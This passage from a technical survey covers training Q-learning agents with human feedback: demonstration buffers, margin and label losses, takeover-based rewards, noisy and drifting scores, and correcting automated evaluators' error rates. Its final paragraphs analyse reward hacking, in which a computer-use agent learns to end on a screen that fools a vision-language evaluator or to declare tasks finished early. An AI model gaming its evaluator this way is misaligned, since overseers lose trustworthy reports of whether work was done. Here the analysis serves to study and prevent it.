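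This result helps to explain why Human Experience Replay failed with much the same method. However, RLPD is an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and Ball and colleagues did not try it on a DQN. Gallici and colleagues stabilised Q-learning with normalised layers, which suggests that the idea also applies to DQNs.

The best share of demonstrations seems to depend on the setting. RLPD worked about equally well with a range of shares, and half was the best compromise, whereas R2D3 needed less than 1%. An agent gains more from demonstrations when it has little experience of its own, and RLPD often had only a few hundred thousand steps, while R2D3 could collect billions.

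### Which parts of DQfD are still in use

Keeping the demonstrations available during training has lasted best. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm and fills half of each batch with earlier data. Such fixed shares have largely replaced DQfD's priority bonus, and newer work adjusts the share automatically. *ROAD* (2026) does this within RLPD. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples recordings more often if they resemble the agent's current behaviour. It reached an average score of 32.0 on walking tasks where the earlier data came from random movement, compared with 16.9 to 22.6 for four other ways of sampling.

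The margin loss is now optional but still used. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for humanoid robots, includes the method CQN-AS, which has a Q-network but no separate policy. It turns each continuous movement into a series of choices among five options, so the max remains easy to compute. Its losses for demonstrations, including one with a margin of 0.1, have nine times the weight of the TD loss. The cross-entropy alternative is also still used. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) tests deep Q-learners that combine it with a TD loss to reproduce animals' movements.

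One recent experiment suggests that such losses also help an agent learn to use images. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Q-function trained on successful demonstrations with the TD loss alone mostly ignored the camera and predicted values from the robot's sense of its own position. Adding a loss that raises the values of demonstrated actions made the Q-function use both. With the full method, robots succeeded 98% of the time on three manipulation tasks. Without the added loss, they succeeded 92% of the time, about the same as with no pretraining.

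Researchers still disagree about pretraining. Ape-X DQfD, R2D3 and RLPD all did well without it. But *XQCfD* (2026) argues that methods which only add demonstrations to the buffer miss a large gain in efficiency, because they don't start from a policy that already imitates the expert. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to train several imitating policies and fill the buffer with their experience before Q-learning begins. Using more policies generally worked better, probably because they try a wider range of actions and so leave fewer Q-values without data to ground them.

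Tests on real robots suggest that the need for such preparation varies. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), filling the buffer with the starting policy's behaviour made learning more stable for a four-legged robot and a model race car, but a robot arm learned well without it.

The weight penalty has the weakest support. Chen and colleagues left it out because it brought no benefit, and Ball and colleagues found that training several Q-networks prevented overfitting better than the penalty did in every kind of task they tested. Chen and colleagues also dropped the multi-step loss because it brought no benefit, but their tasks were small. Ape-X DQfD kept ten-step targets and R2D3 used five-step ones in games and 3D worlds, where a reward may come hundreds of moves after the actions that led to it.

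## Turning critiques of single actions into training losses

The margin loss requires a person who can show the right action. Someone who can only judge what the agent did can also influence the Q-network through its loss. Their judgments are used directly as training labels, so the designer doesn't need a feedback model or have to add anything to the reward.

### Two labels, two losses

If a person calls action a good in state s, no alternative should have a higher Q-value. If they call it bad, at least one alternative should. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, wrote these conditions as losses:

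L_good = max_a' Q(s,a') − Q(s,a)

L_bad = Q(s,a) − max_{a'≠a} Q(s,a') + m, if a has the highest value, and otherwise 0

The margin m is 0.05. The network trains on the TD loss plus λ times the label loss.

Suppose the agent in cell 2 of the corridor can also wait, and its estimates are 0.70 for left, 0.65 for waiting and 0.60 for right.

| Label | Loss | Value that rises | Value that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
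| Right is good | 0.10 | Right | Left |
| Left is good | 0 | – | – |
| Left is bad | 0.10 | Waiting | Left |
| Right is bad | 0 | – | – |

A "bad" label raises the second-ranked action, which the person hasn't judged. In this example, the agent would wait next and would need a second "bad" label before stepping right.

Guan and colleagues wanted the margin to keep a bad action's Q-value at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative. But the published loss falls to zero as soon as the bad action no longer has the highest Q-value. Until then, the margin only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change the gradient. To enforce the gap, the loss would have to stay above zero until the difference reached 0.05.

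### Where labels conflict with the Bellman equation

Correct labels don't conflict with Q-learning. In cell 2, the best achievable values are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. These already satisfy "right is good" and "left is bad", so both label losses are zero. The margin loss for demonstrations would still push the two values further apart. Labels also can't create the loops that praise creates when it is used as reward, because they add no reward for the agent to collect.

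A wrong label does conflict, but it does less harm than a wrong demonstration. Suppose the person labels left as good and waiting isn't an available action. The margin loss would make the agent step left at any λ above 0.171. The label loss has no margin for good actions, so it only makes the two actions' values equal, at 0.81, and the agent has no preference between them. But cell 1's value is then 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 instead of 0.81.

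The same conflict arises when people label every acceptable action "good". Two actions labeled "good" in the same state must have equal values, even if one is better. The people who trained Pac-Man agents for Cederborg and colleagues accepted several ways of winning, so a designer should probably tell trainers that "good" means no alternative is better.

λ sets how much TD error the network will accept to satisfy a label, but sampling matters too. Guan and colleagues set λ to 1 without tuning it, and drew 64 labelled steps and 64 ordinary transitions for each update. If the feedback buffer holds 2,000 steps and the replay buffer 50,000, uniform draws would return to a given labelled step 25 times as often as to a given transition. The label's influence in that state is then far greater than λ = 1 suggests, although TD updates on similar screens offset some of it.

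### EXPAND: marking what matters on the screen

A label doesn't tell the network which part of the screen made the action good or bad. In EXPAND, the method that Guan and colleagues built on these losses, the person also draws boxes around the objects that mattered. The program makes five copies of the screen, blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts, and uses the copies in two ways:

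- It applies the person's label to every copy as well as to the original.
- It adds a loss, with a weight of 0.1, on the difference between the Q-values for the original and for each copy. Changes to the background should leave the values alone.

The underlying learner was a DQN with prioritised replay and five-step targets. Guan and colleagues tested the method on a taxi game, Pong, Asterix, a shortened Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the main experiments, trained agents supplied the labels and hand-written programs marked the objects.

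EXPAND learned to play the taxi game and Pong almost perfectly in 35% fewer steps than the methods without marks. In Enduro, it took 80,000 steps to score consistently above 60, while DQN-TAMER took 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same DQN with labels alone. The program asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so fewer steps meant proportionally fewer labels.

The boxes themselves seem to matter, because blurring or cropping the whole screen didn't help and sometimes hurt. Training the network to match its attention to the boxes failed in all five tasks.

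Three graduate students also trained agents in Enduro, for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave about 16% fewer labels on average when they added marks (2,026 versus 2,405), but the agents trained with marks still learned significantly better. An object detector had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the students mostly deselected the irrelevant ones. Marking would take longer in a game where the detector couldn't identify the objects. The comparison also included only three runs per method.

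### CueLearner: which way an action should change

When the actions are directions of travel, "bad" rules out one of them, while "further left" rules out about half. This probably explains much of why Schiavi and colleagues needed so many fewer labels with directions than with good-or-bad scores. Their system, CueLearner, doesn't put the direction into the Q-network's loss. Before the agent acts, the program applies the predicted correction, φ, repeatedly:

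a_{k+1} = a_k + φ(s,a_k)

In the navigation task, each full correction is 20°, so two reduce a 50° error to 10°. The program stops when the corrections become small or after a set number of them.

In billiards, the double DQN's discount factor was zero, so it predicted only whether the next shot would pocket a ball. The saving of a third in that task is therefore not evidence about rewards that arrive many steps later. The navigation task does provide such evidence, because its discount factor was 0.995. But 50 to 100 demonstrated actions were enough there, while it took 350 to 500 directions. Walking straight towards the goal works well in that task, and a few demonstrations can teach it.

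Programs generated the labels in all of these comparisons. To test human feedback, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing between "optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy steered a real four-legged robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. The researchers report no success rate for the robot, so the test shows that the labelling is practical but not how much it helped.

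Directions can also adjust a finished policy. In simulation, rotating the robot's laser sensor by 15° lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a building unlike the training environments, the corrections didn't help, and larger corrections reduced success from 68% to 61%.

### Corrections that name a better action

A person who knows the better action can provide it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, put such corrections into Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements. A labeller looks at a short stretch of play, picks one step and names a better action. Training then has two stages:

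1. The network trains on the margin loss alone until it chooses the corrected actions often enough.
2. It trains on TD losses and the margin loss together. In unlabelled states, the target network's preferred action serves as a substitute label, which keeps the policy from drifting.

Their method, ICoPro, used labels for at most 1% of transitions. The table gives scores obtained with the larger sets of simulated labels. "Fixed targets" refers to a method adapted from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025). It pulls the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. The adapted version also learns from the game's reward.

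| Game | Labeller | Rainbow without labels | Fixed targets | DQfD-style loss | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 13 | 42 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 771 | 1,155 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 7,729 | 17,814 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 920 | 2,734 | 3,188 |

Training with fixed targets did worse than training without labels in two of these games. Jiang and colleagues blame the preset values, which can't adapt to the scale of the reward. If the goal of the corridor were worth 100, stepping right from cell 2 would be worth 90. Pulling that value towards 1 with equal weight would leave it at 45.5, and an agent in cell 1 would then choose any detour worth more than 41. A margin loss constrains only the differences between actions, so it conflicts less with large rewards. Peng and colleagues designed their method for tasks without rewards, where this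 conflict doesn't arise.

With 500 corrections from people, ICoPro scored 7.8 in Pong. An agent that only imitated those corrections scored −11.3.

### Taking over the controls

A person watching a robot can take control when it makes a mistake. The takeover implies that the robot's last action was bad, and the person's own actions show what to do instead.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward on when a person takes over from the agent. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0, with no reward from the task. If a person takes over each time the agent steps left in the corridor, stepping left gets −1 and stepping right gets 0. The agent can't gain reward by moving in a loop, but it could wait forever without penalty unless the person also takes over when it idles.

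This reward doesn't require the person to act well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, an imitator learns to brake hard at the last moment. Under RLIF, the TD target carries the penalty back to earlier decisions, so the car can learn to avoid the situation.

Luo and colleagues simulated demonstrators who performed poorly but judged well when to step in. In a walking task with a demonstrator at about 20% of expert level, an RLIF agent reached 103% of expert level, while an agent that imitated the corrections reached 12%. When the takeovers came at random, RLIF reached only 19%. It also did worse when the judgement was less accurate, so the method depends on people recognising mistakes they can't correct well themselves.

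With a real person and a robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### HIL-SERL: storing the person's actions

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a later system from the same group that uses corrective actions as training data and takes its reward from the task. The robot earns a reward when a trained image classifier recognises success. The program stores the person's steps in both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer, but stores the robot's own steps only in the replay buffer. Each batch draws equally from the two buffers, so the person's corrections appear more often.

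HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each individual task, including inserting memory cards and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Imitation learners succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

Takeovers mattered most in tasks that require constant adjustment. When training used no takeovers but 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but flipping an object in a pan still worked every time.

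RLIF and HIL-SERL both build on RLPD, so they train an actor alongside the Q-networks. A DQN could use RLIF's rewards with no change to its algorithm. HIL-SERL already uses a DQN to control whether the gripper opens, closes or stays as it is.

### When a rescue rewards the mistake

If a takeover is stored as ordinary experience and the person rescues the robot and completes the task, the reward spreads back to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. With γ = 0.99, a step left from cell 2 followed by a perfect recovery is worth 0.97, and a step right is worth 0.99. Small estimation errors can reverse that order. Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that end in success, because such takeovers inflate the values early in training.

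*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lowers the TD targets for the steps that led to a person taking over from the robot. A model trained on demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed and finds where progress reversed. At the takeover, the program compares the Q-network's values for the person's action and the robot's. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the program subtracts 0.2 from the target of the last faulty step and less from earlier ones. If the person's action already has the higher value, it subtracts nothing.

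On five real tasks, this method and a loss that moves the actor towards the person's actions together raised average success from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%. The person controlled 32.3% of steps instead of 47.1%, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second successor, returns to a loss like the one for "bad" labels. For up to ten steps before each takeover, it pushes the value of the action taken below that of a reference action, which comes from a policy trained on successful human behaviour. On five real tasks, ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 0 to 16.7% with the same 20 demonstrations. HIL-SERL's results vary so much between laboratories that the size of this gap probably depends heavily on the set-up. ReF-HIL also uses the human data in several other ways, and the experiments don't isolate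 the effect of the ranking loss.

Other recent methods combine the same signals differently. *Res-HIL* (2026) shapes the reward with the timing of takeovers and trains a corrective policy on the person's actions, while *OHP-RL* (2026) treats takeovers as preferences. All of them still need someone to watch the robot, so *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when and how to intervene, with a person as backup.

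## Finding and correcting errors in human feedback

Every method so far passes some of the mistakes in the feedback on to the agent. How much harm they do depends on where they occur as well as how often. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, but a few repeated in the same place can teach the agent the wrong action.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a person means to give +1 or −1 but presses the wrong key a fraction e of the time. The average label for a step that deserves +1 is then

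(1 − e)(+1) + e(−1) = 1 − 2e

With e = 0.15, the labels average 0.7 for good steps and −0.7 for bad steps. The errors shrink these averages but don't change their signs, so a feedback model fitted to enough labels still ranks the actions correctly. This is why the robot car of Arakawa and colleagues could learn from facial expressions even though its classifier got the sign wrong 15% of the time.

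The agent needs more labels as the error rate, e, rises. For the average label to lie two standard errors from zero, each action in each state needs about 4 labels when e is 15%, 21 when it is 30%, and nearly 400 when it is 45%.

If the labels are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, mistakes also add a constant to the average label. With an error rate of e = 0.15, a good step averages 0.85 and a bad one 0.15. The constant is harmless if the agent just picks the action with the highest predicted score. But a Q-learner that treats the labels as reward collects the extra 0.15 at every step, which rewards it for prolonging the episode.

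The program can measure the mistake rate e by showing some clips twice. If mistakes are independent, the two labels disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), or 25.5% of the time at e = 0.15. The feedback model's error on labels held back from training is another sign of the mistake rate. With ±1 labels and 15% mistakes, even a perfect model has an average squared error of at least 0.51. If the error on the training labels keeps falling well below that, the network is memorising wrong labels. *GUIDE* holds back one in five trajectories and uses the error on them to decide when to stop training its feedback model.

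Repeated labels reduce the error rate. If three people each make independent mistakes 15% of the time, their majority is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for five people.

### Mistakes in the same place

Now suppose the labels are spread evenly over the corridor's four cells and 15% are wrong, all of them in cell 3. In that cell, 60% of the labels are wrong, and the average label for stepping right is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The agent learns to turn back just before the goal. More labels from the same person only make the feedback model more certain of this wrong value.

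Showing a person the same clip twice doesn't reveal a mistaken belief, because they give the same wrong answer both times. FRESH's confidence threshold doesn't reveal it either, since heads trained on the same wrong labels tend to agree. The overall error rate may look acceptable while the agent keeps failing in one part of the task. To find the cause, the designer has to break the errors down by situation and check a sample from each against the task's outcome or a second person's judgement. The designer can then relabel the affected states.

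Errors can also depend on the size of the reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) divides rewards into intervals and tabulates the probability that a reward in one interval appears as a reward in another. This table can represent errors that change which policy is best.

### What noisy rewards do to the TD target

If human reward is part of the TD target, its noise is too. With ε for noise that averages zero, the target is

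y = r + βh + ε + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

For fixed next-state values, noise that averages zero doesn't change the expected target. Flipping labels with probability e = 0.15 adds noise of this kind, but it also shrinks the correct label to 0.7 times its value.

Noise in the rewards makes the next-state value estimates noisier, which worsens the overestimation caused by taking their maximum. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. At least one is too high three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 instead of 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is 0.09 too high on average.

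A lower learning rate reduces the noise in each estimate. In a table with fixed next-state values, reward noise with standard deviation σ gives the estimate a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)). For ±1 labels with 15% mistakes, σ is 0.71, so the estimate's standard deviation is 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.16 at α = 0.1. Double Q-learning reduces the bias from taking the maximum. A feedback model also helps because it averages many scores before they reach the target.

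If an agent is overestimating, the logs will show predicted Q-values that stay above the discounted reward it later collects. The comparison should use episodes without random moves, because those moves lower the agent's reward whether or not it overestimates. It should also count the same human reward that the agent trains on.

### What silence means

If the program records a person's silence as a score of zero, it can undo earlier teaching. Suppose the person praises every move to the right at first, but later only one in ten. The average score for recent moves to the right falls from 1 to 0.1, so an action that earlier averaged 0.3 now looks better than moving right. Skipping steps that get no feedback, as TAMER does, avoids this error but discards any information in the silence.

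A program can use a trainer's silence as evidence if it has an estimate of how often the trainer comments on good and bad actions. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called SABL that can learn these rates. Suppose a trainer comments on 80% of bad actions but only 30% of good ones. Silence then follows 20% of bad actions and 70% of good ones. If an action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, silence raises the probability that it was good to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78.

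Plotting the number of scores per minute beside the agent's performance helps to show why a person is giving fewer scores. The person has probably tired or stopped watching if the agent keeps failing, but may be satisfied if it is improving. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, saw the second pattern when they trained agents in Minecraft. When an agent learning to walk around the edge of a room briefly forgot what it had learned, the trainers gave more scores, then almost none once it behaved correctly, so they had evidently kept watching. However, the trainers were two of the researchers, and other people might lose interest sooner.

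The continuous mouse ratings in *GUIDE* leave no gaps, but a mouse left in one place produces a steady rating even if the person has stopped paying attention. Long periods without mouse movement would be a warning sign.

### People judge the agent against its usual behaviour

People could still be giving a better agent fewer scores because they are tired. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving.

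People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly by crossing the green squares, adequately by taking a detour, or well by taking the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The table shows the scores for the first step of that episode, which was identical for everyone.

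| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Adequate | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. Fatigue can't explain these differences, because everyone had reached the same point in the session.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's current policy π:

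A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from s onward. Suppose the agent in cell 2 of the corridor steps right with probability p and acts optimally afterwards. Stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. Praise based on the advantage therefore fades as the agent steps right more often, because the advantage of stepping right falls from 0.154 when p is 0.1 to 0.017 when p is 0.9.

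The sign can change as well. Waiting one step in cell 2 is worth 0.81, which is about 0.08 better than average for an agent that almost always steps left and 0.09 worse for one that almost always steps right. So a trainer who first praises waiting and later punishes it may be consistent.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. If the dog behaved adequately throughout, its usual step had an advantage of zero, yet people gave that step an average score of −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for ignoring their earlier feedback.

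### COACH and the trouble with a fixed feedback model

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no feedback model. It uses each score f to adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

A fixed Ĥ(s,a) treats every score as a measurement of the same quantity. If a person gives less praise as the agent improves, the model's predictions fall even though the person still approves. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a wheeled robot. They gave it many quick rewards for standing still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stood still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

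Suppose the model predicts 4 for standing still and 3 for driving forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, praising standing still with a single reward of 1 lowers its prediction to 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving forward.

COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that didn't combine simpler lessons, and tended to forget what it had learned. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used the teaching strategies that COACH was built for, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank with other trainers.

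When a DQN has a separate feedback model, a sign of this fault is that the model predicts lower and lower feedback for an action the agent now performs well. One remedy is to ask people to judge how good the action is regardless of the agent's progress. Another is to use scores only to compare actions that a person judged at about the same time.

### Old scores in a replay buffer

A replay buffer makes the problem last longer, because it mixes judgements of the current agent with judgements of much weaker versions. Arumugam and colleagues faced this when they extended COACH to deep networks. Their buffer stores each score with up to ten preceding steps, along with the probability the policy gave each action at the time. When the program reuses a step, it multiplies the update by

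π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)

An action whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a weight of 4, the ratio of the new probability to the old. This corrects for the change in the action's probability, but not for the change in how the person would rate it. A +1 given for a small improvement stays a +1 after the agent has learned something better. A DQN also can't use the ratio in the same way, because apart from random moves it always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

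The method worked with fewer than 100 scores, in 10 to 15 minutes of training per run. Replaying old scores sometimes caused brief lapses, but the agent usually recovered after a few more updates. A Deep TAMER agent on the same tasks sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned.

A DQN can store the time of each score and give older scores less weight, or discard them when the agent's policy has changed substantially. If the feedback model predicts recent scores much less accurately than old ones, the old scores have probably become misleading.

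### Can Q-learning use relative scores as rewards?

The advantage can also be written as

A^π(s,a) = E[ r + γV^π(s') ] − V^π(s)

A perfect score for an action, judged against a fixed policy π, equals the environment reward plus a potential-based bonus with V^π as the potential. If a person scored every action perfectly against that same policy, a Q-learner could therefore treat the scores as reward and find the best policy without getting caught in loops.

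Correct feedback can become misleading as the policy changes. Suppose the buffer holds a score of 0.9 for stepping right from cell 2, given when the agent finished from cell 3 but always turned back in cell 2. It also holds a score of 0 for stepping left from cell 3, given earlier, when the agent never finished. Both scores were correct advantages when they were given, but together they reward the agent for moving back and forth between the two cells.

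Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, tested Q-learning on advantage scores in a 10-by-10 grid. Q-learning performed well over ten runs, but they could not prove that it always would, because the policy and the scores affect each other. They suggest that lowering the learning rate carefully might keep both stable.

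They also examined a scheme in which the trainer gives a score of 1 for the desired action and 0 for any other. They argue that Q-learning then finds the trainer's policy, but their argument assumes that the agent can keep earning 1s forever. It therefore doesn't cover tasks like the corridor, where the scores stop once the agent reaches the goal.

COACH itself is flawed because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a reward of about 10 soon and about 14 later. The earlier reward is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH still learns to take the later one. Shah and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began.

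### Standards that drift during a session

In a search task, a person may praise any exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the target.

If a person starts scoring more harshly, the average scores of two behaviors can reverse their ranking. Suppose a person at first scores exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2, and later lowers both by 0.7, to −0.1 and −0.5. The person prefers exploring throughout. But if 90% of the standing still happens early and 90% of the exploring happens late, standing still averages 0.13 and exploring −0.03, so a model fitted to the raw scores learns the wrong preference.

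A program can look for drift in a person's scoring by comparing the scores of similar clips from different times. *Pref-GUIDE* does this with clips at least 100 time steps apart and finds very different scores for nearly identical behaviour. Random mistakes could also produce differences, but those shouldn't grow with the time between clips.

*Pref-GUIDE* tests its correction on the recorded scores of the 50 people in *GUIDE*. They had trained agents to bowl, to find treasure in a partly hidden maze, and to catch an opponent in hide-and-seek. *GUIDE* had made the most difference in the two maze tasks. Averaged over all 50 trainers, its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of the continuous Deep TAMER. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly. *Pref-GUIDE* changes only the reward model that takes over when the person leaves:

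1. It takes ten consecutive scored clips, covering about five seconds.
2. It compares every pair of clips in this window, which turns 10 scores into 45 comparisons.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, it counts the clips as equally good. On a scale from −1 to 1, this means a difference of less than 0.1.
4. It trains a reward model on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

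In the example above, every window that contains both behaviours gives the correct preference. The drawback is that the program never directly compares behaviour from the start of the session with behaviour from the end.

With scores from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this method outperformed *GUIDE* on all three tasks. Removing either the short windows or the allowance for ties lowered performance. With scores from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than *GUIDE* at finding treasure. Short windows correct for changes in a person's scoring standard, but not for careless scoring.

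### When people disagree

A second version, *Pref-GUIDE* Voting, combines feedback from all 50 evaluators. It trains a separate reward model for each person and has the models vote on which clip in a pair is better. The share of votes becomes the training label, so a pair that splits the models 30 to 20 gets 0.6 instead of 1.

Voting did best on all three tasks, whether the agents came from the top 15 trainers or from all 50. In the two maze tasks, it beat a detailed reward written by experts. Training one model on everyone's combined data worked better in Bowling than in the mazes, where people gave conflicting scores to similar behaviour. Replacing the share of votes with a simple majority lowered performance.

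The comparison with *GUIDE* involves unequal amounts of human feedback. Fifty people giving ten minutes each provide more than eight hours, while each *GUIDE* agent learned from one person's ten minutes. The results show that pooling existing feedback helps, but they don't show whether a designer with a fixed budget should hire more people or ask one person for more labels.

Voting also relies on disagreement being mostly error. If two people repeatedly label the same clips, and each is consistent but they disagree with each other, they probably want different things. In Pong, for instance, one might care about hitting the ball and the other about winning points. An average of their scores may suit neither, so the designer has to decide which goal the agent should pursue.

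When people share a goal but differ in reliability, their votes can have different weights. If a person's labels are correct with probability C, the evidence rule in Advise gives each of their votes a weight of log(C/(1 − C)). This is 2.2 at C = 0.9 and 0.41 at C = 0.6, so one person at 0.9 slightly outweighs five people at 0.6 who all vote the other way. Labels on clips with known answers provide an estimate of C, but the rule still fails if people share a misconception.

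### Correcting an evaluator with known error rates

Poole and Lee point out that when a classifier reads feedback from faces or brain signals, its mistakes add to the person's own. Automated evaluators, which judge the agent without a person, also make mistakes. But designers can measure a program's error rates on examples with known answers and correct the reward accordingly.

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. With r̃ for its verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected reward is

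r̂ = (r̃ − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

A pass counts as (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. On average, attempts then earn the same rewards that a perfect evaluator would give. A successful attempt earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a failed one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, after rounding.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) introduced this kind of correction to reinforcement learning. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Their formula divides by 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. In the example this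 is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the two versions agree.

A third of the 7,560 tasks were reserved for measuring the evaluator's error rates. The agents trained on the remaining tasks and on tasks from other datasets. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
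| One model for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction raised success by 5.1 percentage points on average with separate models and by 1.6 points with a shared one. Removing bias is unlikely to explain this pattern. If the error rates are fixed, the expected raw verdict in the example is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the true reward, which ranks policies in the same order as the true reward when attempts are equally long. The correction should matter more for a shared model, because the evaluator's error rates differ between operating systems, yet the gain there was smaller. The scale of the corrected rewards may have suited the training algorithm better, or the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

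The study used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the correction would help a DQN. But the correction could still keep a DQN from learning to give up on long tasks. Suppose an agent can declare a task finished at any time, and the evaluator's verdict is its reward. With raw verdicts, declaring the task finished immediately earns 0.2 on average, while completing it in n moves earns 0.9γ^(n−1). At γ = 0.9, giving up is the better choice once the task takes 16 moves or more. With the correction, giving up earns nothing on average, which removes the incentive.

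As with a learned reward model, the program should store the raw feedback in the replay buffer and apply the current correction each time it draws a batch.

### When the correction makes things worse

The correction magnifies noise when an evaluator is only slightly better than chance. The published results for Linux imply that the evaluator failed 52% of successful attempts and passed 25% of unsuccessful ones. The divisor is then only 0.23, so a pass counts as 3.3 and a fail as −1.1. For successful attempts, the corrected reward has a standard deviation of 2.2, more than twice the difference in average reward between success and failure. In a DQN, this noise would also increase the overestimation from the max. Limiting the corrected reward's range reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

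Errors in the measured rates also bias the reward. If the true false-positive rate is 0.2 but the designer estimates it at 0.1, a failed attempt earns 0.125 on average instead of zero. With a sample of 100 failed attempts, the designer can estimate a rate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04. With 20 attempts, the standard error is about 0.09.

Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the rates may change as the agent learns and reaches different screens. This can lead to reward hacking. Suppose failed attempts pass 20% of the time on average, but those that end on a particular screen pass 60% of the time. The correction still uses the average, so a failure that ends on that screen receives a reward of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.57. A success that is hard to see in a screenshot and passes only 40% of the time receives 0.29, so the agent would learn to produce the misleading screen.

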